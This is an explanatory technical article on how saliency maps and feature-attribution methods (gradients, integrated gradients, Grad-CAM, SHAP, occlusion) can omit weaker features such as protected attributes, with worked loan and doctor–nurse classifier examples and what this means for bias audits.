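# Whether saliency maps leave out minor features that affect a model's output, and what this means for detecting bias

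## What a saliency map shows and how it is used to look for bias

A saliency map is a picture or list that scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, the map is usually a coloured overlay, with warm colours where the scores are high. For a loan application, it is a list of the form's entries with a score beside each. A feature is a part or property of the input, such as a pixel, a region, a word or a column in a table, and its score is called its attribution. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for a saliency map, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map.

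Researchers developed these maps because neural networks are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they produced a particular output. Developers and auditors now also use the maps to look for bias, for instance to check whether a model that scores borrowers relies on their sex or race. The risk is that a map may mark only features that mattered to the output but leave out a weaker one that also mattered.

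### Scores and probabilities

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. For example, one might sort photographs of hospital staff into "doctor" and "nurse". For each photograph, it computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. It then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2.0 for "doctor" and 1.0 for "nurse" become probabilities of 73% and 27%.

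Many saliency methods explain the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred raw scores because the probability of one class can rise when only the scores of the others fall. The choice affects how large an effect looks. With two outcomes and a single logit, adding 0.2 to the logit raises a probability of 50% to 55%, but a probability of 95% only to about 96%.

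The loan example is invented and deliberately simple. To compute the logit for "will repay", a lender's model starts at −1.2, adds 0.05 for every thousand of annual income, subtracts 0.04 for every percentage point of income spent on debt, and adds 0.2 if the applicant is a man. A woman who earns 70,000 and spends 35% of it on debt gets a logit of 0.9, which is a 71% probability of repayment.

### Five ways of computing the scores

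The gradient method, as Simonyan and colleagues applied it to image networks, measures how steeply the class score rises or falls with a tiny change in one pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour channels. A pixel appears bright if the score is highly sensitive to it. This sensitivity can differ from what the pixel contributed to the score, because a score that has levelled off no longer changes with the feature that raised it.

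To deal with this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. Their method needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there". For photographs they suggest a black image. The software moves from the baseline to the real input in small equal steps, computes the gradient at each step and accumulates the results. For feature *i* the attribution is

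$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the model's output, *x* the input, *x′* the baseline, and α the fraction of the way from one to the other. Between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact integral. The attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a rule known as the completeness axiom. So importance means a share of that difference, and a different baseline can produce different shares.

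Grad-CAM works on regions instead of pixels. It was built for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids, each responding to some kind of visual pattern. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) took the grids from the last convolutional layer, weighted each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, added them up and set every negative total to zero. In the networks they mostly used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. Importance here means evidence for one class, and the map shows only roughly where that evidence is. Setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the class from the map.

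Occlusion measures a region's importance by how much the model's output drops when only that region is covered. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. The results depend on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35. Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) points out that covering one box at a time cannot show what would happen if several were covered together.

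Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP on them. The calculation starts from the model's average output. It then reveals the features one at a time, notes how far the expected output moves with each, and averages those movements over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features all this shrinks to a short formula: the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average value. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 50,000 and spends 30% of it on debt, and half of all applicants are men. The average logit is then 0.2, and the woman's attributions are these:

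| Feature | Her value | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 70 | 50 | 0.05 | +1.0 |
| Debt (% of income) | 35 | 30 | −0.04 | −0.2 |
| Man (1) or woman (0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Adding these contributions to the average output of 0.2 gives her logit of 0.9. Importance in this sense is a feature's contribution relative to the average output, averaged over every order in which the features can be added. Software has to approximate this for images, because even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many possible orders to calculate exactly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a related method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input and displays a fixed number of features with their weights.

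Attribution methods measure different quantities, so they can disagree even when each is computed correctly. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values attribute one half to each number, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical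 rankings.

### Protected attributes, proxies and the counterfactual test

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic whose use in decisions is restricted by law or by a policy. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership.

Removing the column for sex or race from a lender's data does not remove all the information about it, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. Zip code is a familiar proxy for race in lending, since neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up. Photographs have no such column to remove. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which analyses a classifier of celebrity portraits, describes gender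 as a cue spread across the image, with hair length, eyeshadow and lips each carrying part of the information. A saliency map of a portrait can therefore mark places where signs of sex appear, but there is no single spot for sex itself.

A counterfactual test measures an attribute's effect directly by changing one feature and observing how the output changes. In the loan example, changing only "woman" to "man" moves the logit from 0.9 to 1.1 and the probability of repayment from 71% to 75%. The SHAP attribution of −0.1 is half the size of this effect because SHAP compares the applicant with a half-male average, while the test compares her with a man. The test leaves the proxies unchanged, so it measures only the direct effect of the entry for sex. The tester also has to know what to change. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021)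 imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre, where the centre stamps the time in a corner of its images. A developer who knows about the stamp can compare images with and without it. They write that for almost all datasets, nobody can realistically anticipate every such artefact.

### The audit by inspection

Saliency maps are meant to let an auditor look for bias without listing suspect features beforehand. The auditor produces maps for a batch of inputs and judges whether the marked features are legitimate. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a known error in a medical dataset, where the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. Someone looking at the raw data and the predictions would struggle to spot this, but an explanation would list "patient ID" among the reasons. The researchers also trained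 a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The best-known saliency-map audit for a protected attribute is Selvaraju and colleagues' study of a doctor–nurse classifier. They trained it on the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM maps marked the face and hairstyle, and the classifier was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. This was because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses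 and female doctors, kept the class sizes the same and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The maps now marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves, and they wrote that the new model "looks at the right regions".

The evidence that the first model used sex is stronger than the evidence that the second ignores faces. The maps, the pattern of errors and the make-up of the training data together show that the first model used sex. For the second model, the evidence is the maps and a better accuracy figure, and that figure fits a model that still uses the face a little about as well as one that ignores it.

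Later work made this inspection routine. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) describes manually examining 50 Grad-CAM maps for each subgroup and each model and counting those that appeared to show bias. More recently, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) used Grad-CAM maps to judge whether a corrected gender classifier relies on relevant or spurious features. SHAP is the usual tool for tabular data. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), industry practitioners use it extensively, and a high value for age or race suggests a significant influence that may raise legal or ethical concerns. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a regulator who finds zip code third in a credit model's SHAP ranking and concludes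 that the model discriminates by proxy. It warns that when two features carry nearly the same information, retraining from another random starting point could drop zip code to eighth.

Bias studies vary in how much they rely on such inspections. *Attention IoU* (2025) reports that most work on bias in trained vision models still compares outputs, such as error rates for different groups, and that some bias-inspection tools add maps of individual images. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) pairs its maps with a measurement. One network edits a chest X-ray to remove signs of the patient's sex, and a second network tries to tell the sex from the result. As the editing gets stronger, the hotspot for "male" over the lower lungs shrinks and the probability of "male" falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so the evidence does not rest on the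 map alone. Claims that explanations help fairness are nonetheless common. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) found seven typical claims across 175 papers and attached caveats to them.

Looking for bias with a saliency map is difficult partly because the map shows which areas of an image mattered to the model, and the auditor has to work out which feature of those areas it used. One of Google PAIR's demonstration models relied on the animal's colour to recognise cats and dogs. Its maps marked the face and body, as one would hope, so a viewer could easily have approved the model.

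If a saliency map highlights hair, an auditor will naturally conclude that the model uses something about hair. If hair is unmarked in map after map, the auditor concludes that the model does not use it, and perhaps that it does not use sex at all. This second conclusion follows only if the maps would have shown the attribute had the model used it. Zhou and colleagues explicitly state that the procedure assumes the attribution method works correctly and "does not miss influential features".

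Suppose the lender in the example prints only the two largest attributions for each applicant. The woman's report lists income at +1.0 and debt at −0.2. Both numbers are correct, but the report omits sex, even though changing that entry would have raised her probability of repayment by four percentage points. Real models and maps are far less transparent than this example, and an auditor rarely has the formula to check against. This makes it harder to tell whether a map that is correct in what it marks has left out something that changed the output.

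## Faithful explanations and complete explanations

An explanation is faithful if its statements about the model are true. It is complete if it names every feature whose effect on the output exceeds a stated size. The lender's two-line report, which left out sex, was faithful but incomplete.

### One loan decision, three explanations

Take another applicant to the same lender, a man who earns 40,000 and spends 30% of it on debt. Measured from a baseline of no income, no debt and "woman", his income contributes +2.0 to the logit, his debt −1.2 and his sex +0.2. The model starts at −1.2, so his logit is −0.2, which is a 45% probability of repayment. A woman with the same finances gets 40%. Here are three explanations of his result, with completeness judged at a threshold of 0.1:

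| Explanation | Income | Debt | Sex | Faithful? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two true entries | +2.0 | −1.2 | not named | yes | no |
| Three wrong entries | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.6 | no | yes |
| Three true entries | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | yes | yes |

In absolute value, the true contributions add up to 3.4, and the omitted 0.2 is about 6% of that. A report that covers the other 94% is still no use to an auditor who wants to know about sex. The wrong list would be more useful because, although it exaggerates the effect of sex, it gives the auditor a reason to run a counterfactual test, which would correct the number.

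The two-entry list is faithful if its heading is "main reasons", but not if its heading is "the only things the model used". Saliency maps usually have no heading, so viewers have to decide what an unmarked area means. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were likely to misread explanations when they struggled to identify what those explanations left unspecified. Some researchers consider the omission itself unfaithful. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define faithfulness as capturing the model's true decision process, and warn that partial information can mislead users just as incorrect information can.

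The distinction between soundness and completeness comes from formal logic. A deductive system is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, applied these terms to explanations of software, describing soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". In their terms, explaining a complicated model with a simpler one reduces soundness, and explaining only some of its reasoning reduces completeness. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, kept both descriptions but renamed soundness "correctness". They reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked. Such evidence consists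 of a few examples that look reasonable, which cannot establish either property.

### Why completeness needs a threshold and a unit

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that revealing every parameter and operation in a neural network gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations for a single image. Almost every pixel has some effect on such a network's output, even if it is tiny, so a saliency map that included every effect would have to mark nearly the whole image.

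So somebody has to choose a threshold. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), which tests explanation methods on computer-drawn birds, counts a part of the image as unimportant if removing it lowers the logit of the target class by less than 5%. This threshold is proportional to the logit, so in a confident decision with a logit of 10, it ignores effects below 0.5, which would include the effect of sex in the loan example. In a closer decision with a logit of 1, it ignores only effects below 0.05, and the same effect would have to be listed.

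Whether an explanation counts as complete depends on the unit as much as the threshold. Suppose a portrait classifier picks up signs of sex from 2,000 pixels of hair, eyes and mouth, each of which adds 0.0001 to the logit, for a total of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1 per pixel, an explanation can leave out all of these pixels and still count as complete, but if the same threshold applies per concept, it must include sex. Hesse and colleagues used bird parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail) as their unit because people think about birds in terms of parts rather than pixels. An audit for bias needs the concept as its unit, but a saliency map scores pixels or regions, so even a map that is complete in its own unit doesn't show how much the concept mattered.

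### Different things called "completeness"

Researchers use the word "completeness" for several different properties, and a method that has one of them may lack the others.

Nauta and colleagues define completeness as the extent to which an explanation describes the model, and Hesse and colleagues adopt this meaning when they speak of describing all aspects of the model's decision. This is close to what an auditor wants, but Nauta and colleagues divide completeness into two kinds. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes. Output-completeness is whether the explanation accounts for the output, which for a saliency map means whether the set of important features is "sufficient to explain the output". They use two extreme maps to show how output-completeness differs from correctness. A map that marks only one relevant pixel may be correct but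 is probably not output-complete, while a map that marks the whole image is output-complete but its scores are probably wrong.

The completeness axiom requires the feature scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) lists SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that satisfy it. In the loan example, the three true entries and the three wrong entries each add up to 1.0, which is the man's logit minus the baseline logit, so both lists satisfy the axiom. Sarpong and Commey note that when several features differ from the baseline, the axiom implies only that at least one of them gets a nonzero score.

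In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) use "completeness" in a third sense, to mean that the marked pixels are enough to produce the label. They note in a footnote that other work uses the word for scores that sum to the logit. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations, which requires accuracy as well as coverage. Logicians also speak of the "complete reason" for a decision, which combines all the sets of features that would each force it.

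These differences affect how to read claims that a method is complete. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) concluded that attribution methods explain a model only partially, and found no metric for how complete such explanations are. Gupta and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues have since published scores they call completeness. Both rely largely on whether the marked parts are enough for the classification, which is an easier standard than identifying everything that affected it.

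### Gupta's test and what it can miss

Gupta and colleagues treat a saliency map as a proof that the network gives an image a certain label. To check the proof, they rank the pixels by their scores, keep only the highest-ranked ones, turn the rest grey and give the result to the network. They repeat this for every number of pixels, from one to the whole image, and average the probabilities of the label. Call this average *g*, and call the probability on the untouched image *f*. Leaving aside small cut-offs for labels with almost no probability, the scores are

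$$\text{completeness}=\min\left(\frac{g}{f},\,1\right)\qquad\text{soundness}=\min\left(\frac{f}{g},\,1\right)$$

A map has low completeness when it fails to support a label that the network gives, and low soundness when it supports a label more strongly than the network does.

One example is a photograph of a desk with a computer on it. The network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67. When the image is masked using one method's map for "desk", that probability averages 0.65, so the map's completeness is 0.65 divided by 0.67, or 0.97. With a second method's map, it averages 0.70, which earns the full completeness score of 1. But the network gives "desktop computer" a probability of only 0.13 on the original image, while masking with the second method's map for that label gives an average of 0.29, so that map's soundness is only about 0.44.

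Soundness is necessary because the shape of the grey area can itself affect the network's answer. In one photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, but Gupta and colleagues found a mask that raised the average probability to about 0.71. So getting the same answer on a masked image does not prove that the visible pixels caused the original answer.

A map can do well on either score without finding weak features. Suppose a classifier labels people as doctors or nurses, and in one photograph a white coat adds 2.0 to the logit for "doctor" and a man's face adds 0.2. The coat and the face each cover a tenth of the image, the other pixels have no effect, and an entirely grey image has a logit of 0. The full photograph therefore has a 90% probability of "doctor". One map ranks the coat first and the face last. If each effect builds up evenly as its pixels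 appear, the masked images average 0.87 and the map's completeness is 0.96. Another map correctly ranks the face directly after the coat and scores 0.98, so finding the feature that an auditor cares about raises the score by only 0.02.

A map can do fairly well on this test without any information about the model. Gupta and colleagues included a map that was just a blob at the centre of every image, and it scored 0.64 for completeness on images of ten kinds of object. Four of the five earlier saliency methods in the comparison scored between 0.56 and 0.61. The fifth scored 0.71, and the new method scored 0.84. Gupta and colleagues recommend the two scores as a sanity check and warn against treating them as proof that a method is safe to deploy.

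### Deletion and retention tests

Gupta's completeness score is a version of the retention test, which keeps the marked features, removes everything else and measures how much of the output remains. The deletion test removes the marked features instead. Sarpong and Commey, following DeYoung and colleagues, give the definitions common in work on text. Sufficiency is the output on the full input minus the output on the marked features alone, and should be small for a good explanation. Comprehensiveness is the output on the full input minus the output without the marked features, and should be large.

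For the loan applicant with a 45% probability of repayment, "removing" an entry can mean setting it to the baseline. The tests then give these results:

| Entries listed | Probability with only these kept | Probability with these removed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | 40% | 27% |
| Income, debt, sex | 45% | 23% |

The list without sex has a sufficiency of 5 percentage points, compared with 0 for the full list, and a comprehensiveness of 18 points, compared with 22. Someone who saw both rows would notice the difference, but an auditor normally has only one map and no complete list to compare it with, so 18 points looks like a good result.

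Many versions of these tests check only whether the decision changes, so they cannot detect even this difference. Suppose the lender approves anyone above 35%. The man is still approved, at 40%, when only income and debt are kept, and he is refused, at 27%, when both are removed. The incomplete list therefore passes both tests, as the complete list does.

The retention test seems better at detecting weak features because its shortfall measures the net effect of all the omitted features, but it can miss features whose effects cancel. Suppose the model also subtracted 0.2 for applicants over 60, and the man were 65. The omitted effects of sex and age would cancel, and income and debt alone would reproduce his score exactly. The list would get a perfect sufficiency score even though it left out two protected attributes.

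Deletion is better at catching omissions of strong features. If the model still gives the same confident answer after the marked features are removed, some unmarked features must be enough to support it. A weak feature can't do this alone, so omitting it from the map barely changes the test result. Testers can also remove one feature at a time, which Nauta and colleagues call single deletion, and compare the drop in the model's output with the feature's score. Removing only the entry for sex would reveal the missing 5 points. But the tester has to know which feature to check, as in a counterfactual test.

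Deleting part of an image creates a further problem, because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data and the output may change for that reason alone. Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the result with random deletions and counting only significant changes. This is sensible for strong features, but a real effect as small as that of sex in the loan example could easily be lost among the changes that the unfamiliar input causes. Some researchers avoid the problem by training a new model on the altered images, but then they are testing the map against a different model from the one it explains.

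Deletion scores can also be uninformative in practice. Gupta and colleagues found that a map of random numbers scored 0.45 on the deletion test, where lower is better. It beat two of the five earlier methods in their comparison and the standard version of their own method, which scored 0.50. They concluded that the test provided little signal on those data.

### How much an explanation may leave out

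Every usable explanation leaves something out, so omission alone is not a fair criticism of saliency maps. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) argues that saliency methods are abstractions of a model and must sacrifice some information. It argues against the idea of one ideal method that passes every test, and proposes documenting what each method keeps and gives up. One of the documented properties is minimality, meaning that a map highlights few unnecessary features. On faithfulness, the textbook chapter *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that no attribution method whose reasoning is much simpler than the model's can be perfectly sound, and that most such methods are meant only to show that some features mattered more than others.

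Short explanations also have practical advantages. One of the nine people Boggust and colleagues interviewed is a computational biologist who works with long sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. If a map marked hundreds of them, the biologist's colleagues might have to work through all the interactions by hand. Research outside computing also supports brevity. The Psychonomic Society's *A little explanation goes a long way (and further than facts)* describes a study in which 66% of participants who received an explanation about antibiotics said they would replace the last few days of a prescription if they lost the pills, compared with fewer than half in the other two groups. It quotes the psychologists Weisman and Markman, who argue that a well-made explanation is probably better than a full curriculum, in which details might obscure the central message.

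However, people are not reliable judges of what an explanation leaves out. *How people detect incomplete explanations* notes that people can always add detail to a causal explanation, and proposes that they consider one complete when they can build a single mental model from it. *New theory on explanatory completeness* reports five studies that support this kind of account. If the theory is right, "income was good but debt was high" should feel complete to most readers, because it makes a coherent story and nothing in it hints at a third factor.

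The shortest explanation is also not always the one that people understand best. Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people explanations of why a music recommender had chosen certain songs, varying how sound and how complete the explanations were. Three of the four highest scores for understanding the system came from the group with the soundest and most complete explanations. Most of the group with medium levels of both, which the researchers had expected to do best, scored near the bottom. Overall, completeness helped more than soundness. Each group had only about four people, so these results are only suggestive, and none of the explanations concerned a protected attribute. But they count against the assumption that extra detail will overwhelm people.

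What an explanation may leave out depends on its purpose, and this is the stronger reply to the case for brevity. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a fairly short list of features with no false entries, because acting on a false one would waste effort. The scientist can weed out false entries but worries more about omissions, which could hide a discovery. An auditor looking for bias is in the scientist's position, because one more test can rule out a false alarm about sex, while an omission can end the investigation.

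The interviews in *Saliency Cards* show the same split. The biologist wanted minimal maps, but a developer of saliency methods wanted to see every feature relevant to a prediction, to make sure that models had not learned spurious correlations. A third interviewee studied fairness and ran counterfactual tests on sensitive attributes. Boggust and colleagues warn that in this work, a method that responds poorly to changes in the input might indicate that the attribute is unimportant even though the model's decision is unfair. A user could then deploy a discriminatory model.

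It also matters who chooses what an explanation leaves out. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limits, and worse if someone has optimised it to hide undesirable attributes. They would let users ask for a more detailed but less simple explanation.

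In the loan example, setting different thresholds for different features would mostly resolve the conflict between brevity and completeness. The lender could drop small contributions from ordinary entries and still report the contribution of every protected attribute, whatever its size, which would add one line to the man's explanation.

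## How saliency methods and their displays lose weaker features

A lender can report how much each protected attribute contributed only if the explanation method computed those contributions correctly. Some methods give a weaker feature a score of zero. Others give it a correct small score, but the saliency map then shows it too dark to see. In the second case, a better display can recover the feature because its score is still in the raw data.

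### Features that compete for the same effect

Suppose a portrait classifier looks for two signs of sex, one in the hair and one in the make-up, and outputs whichever is stronger. In one portrait the sign in the hair measures 1.0 and the sign in the make-up 0.9, so the output is max(1.0, 0.9) = 1.0. With a baseline of zero for both, four common methods give these scores:

| Method | Hair | Make-up |
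|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The gradient for make-up is zero because a tiny change in it leaves the output at 1.0. Integrated gradients also assign make-up zero, because the hair term is larger at every step after the baseline. Shapley values average each feature's effect over both orders in which the features can be added. Make-up adds 0.9 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value is 0.45. Hair adds 1.0 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so its value is 0.55. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both sum to 1.0, so both satisfy the completeness axiom, even though integrated gradients omit make-up and Shapley values assign it nearly half the total.

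The zero for make-up agrees with a counterfactual test, since removing only the make-up from this portrait would not change the output. But a developer who sees the map and edits out the hair would expect the effect of sex to disappear. Instead, the output falls only to 0.9, because the make-up then keeps it high. Shapley values do better here, but they can also be zero for a feature that matters to a decision.

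A single feature can also lose its score if the output has levelled off. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, discuss the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x* produced the whole output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly give *x* a score of 1, because they include the stretch where the function rises. This solves saturation in one feature but doesn't solve competition between two.

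Training can also favor one feature over another that is equally informative. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers pairs of such features that are strongly correlated. In gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, the feature that the first tree picks gets a larger attribution than the other by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 5. This difference is accurate, because the model does rely less on the second feature. But retraining can reverse which feature scores higher, as in the zip-code example. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models brings the rate of such reversals below 1% and leaves the two features tied.

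### Searches for the smallest sufficient region

Some methods search for a small region that is enough to produce the label. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) describes several. Learning to Explain hides as much of the image as it can while keeping the original prediction. Extremal Perturbations finds the best region of each size, then picks the smallest one that pushes the model's output past a set threshold.

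Such a search stops once the parts of the image it has selected are enough to produce the label. In the example of the doctor's photograph, the white coat and the man's face each cover a tenth of the image. The coat alone gives "doctor" a probability of 88%, and the coat and face together give 90%. With a threshold of 85%, the search returns only the coat.

Replacing the threshold with a penalty on size changes little. Suppose the search maximises the probability minus λ times the fraction of the image that it keeps. Adding the coat raises the probability from 50% to 88%, which outweighs the penalty for any λ below 3.8. Adding the face takes up the same area but raises the probability by only another 2 percentage points, which outweighs the penalty only if λ is below about 0.2. For any λ between these values, a nearly twentyfold range, the best region includes the coat but not the face.

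Strong features can disappear in the same way if they are duplicates. The supplement to *Soft Local Completeness* shows an artificial image with two identical birds side by side, which a classifier labels "indigo bunting" with a score of 0.9999. The score is 0.9992 with only the left half visible and 0.9955 with only the right half. A search for the smallest sufficient region would need only one bird, so its map would leave out the other.

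Covering part of an image can by itself change a model's answer, which is a problem for these searches, as it is for occlusion, LIME, SHAP and deletion tests. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Covering parts of the scans systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy". They reduced this bias by fitting a small linear correction to the model's outputs, after which LIME and SHAP ranked features more accurately on a standard sufficiency test.

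### Coarse maps

Grad-CAM weights each of a network's grids by its average gradient, so small opposite gradients elsewhere in a grid can cancel out a local effect. Suppose one grid of 14 by 14 cells responds to faces, and the gradient of the "doctor" score is 0.39 in the cell with the man's face and −0.002 in each of the other 195 cells. The average is zero, so the grid's response to the face adds nothing to the map. A later method, LayerCAM, avoids this by weighting each cell by its own gradient, although it counts only positive gradients.

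Setting negative totals to zero can also hide a face. If the man's face adds 0.2 to a cell but a nurse's badge in the same cell subtracts 0.3, the total is −0.1 and the cell stays blank. More seriously for a bias audit, if a woman's face lowers the "doctor" score, the Grad-CAM map for "doctor" cannot show that, however large the effect is. The auditor would be more likely to see it on the map for "nurse".

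Maps that keep negative scores can show features that lower the probability of a prediction. Haddad and colleagues combined photographs of an indigo bunting and a goldfinch into one image and explained the prediction "goldfinch". Their map gave the bunting's body negative scores because its presence lowered the probability of "goldfinch".

Grad-CAM's coarse resolution can also hide small features. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, one Grad-CAM cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. An earring of 8 by 8 pixels fills a quarter of a cell, so the map cannot separate it from the ear or hair around it. Software then enlarges the grid to fit the photograph, blending the values of neighbouring cells. If the cell containing the coat's collar has a value of 1.0 and the cell above, containing the chin, has 0.1, the map shows 0.55 halfway between their centres. A viewer would probably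 mistake the chin's weak highlighting for blur from the collar.

### Effects spread over many pixels

Even a method that gives every pixel the right score can produce a map on which a weaker feature is practically invisible, because the map shows the score of each pixel, not the feature's total. Suppose a stethoscope covers 400 pixels and contributes 0.8 to the output, while signs of sex in the face and hair cover 10,000 pixels and contribute 0.2. The totals differ by a factor of 4. But if each contribution is spread evenly, each stethoscope pixel scores 0.002 and each face or hair pixel scores 0.00002, which is a factor of 100.

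Computer displays commonly use brightness levels from 0 to 255. If the stethoscope gets 255, the face and hair get about 3, which looks black. Colouring each region by its total score instead would give the face and hair 64, making them easy to see. But someone would first have to define the regions and decide that the face and hair belong together.

Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point with a photograph of a bicycle. Removing any single pixel would leave the bicycle recognisable, but removing all the pixels of a wheel would matter a great deal. They conclude that the importance of a part cannot be deduced from the importance of its individual pixels. It can be in the stethoscope example, where the contributions add up, but in a real network the pixels interact, so the sum over a region may differ from the effect of changing the whole region.

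### Brightness, clipping and outlines

The last step is to turn the scores into a picture. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured how much this step loses. They began with the obvious approach of giving the highest score full brightness and scaling the others in proportion. For a photograph that the network labelled "fireboat", the map showed water jets on the left of the image but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat.

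The integrated gradients map looked much like one that showed only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. Each image had about a million pixels, and a map would have to show around 150,000 of them to cover 80% of the total. The result was similar for all three attribution methods tested, so it was not specific to integrated gradients.

Weaker features disappear from the display because the scores vary so widely. In the fireboat example, the highest score was about 25 times the score of the last pixel needed to cover 75% of the total. If the highest-scoring pixel is shown at the maximum brightness of 255, that last pixel is shown at about 10, which people cannot tell from black.

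A simple remedy is clipping, which lowers every score above a set limit to that limit. When Sundararajan and colleagues clipped the scores at the 99th percentile, so that the top 1% of pixels all had the same brightness, the ratio fell from 25 to 5. The pixel at the 75% mark now had a brightness of about 50 and was visible. However, viewers can no longer compare the strongest pixels with one another.

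Clipping can make a weak feature much easier to see. In the stethoscope example, the 400 strongest pixels make up 0.8% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, so the 99th percentile falls among the pixels of the face and hair. Clipping there gives both features full brightness. The weaker feature is now visible, but it looks as important as the stronger one.

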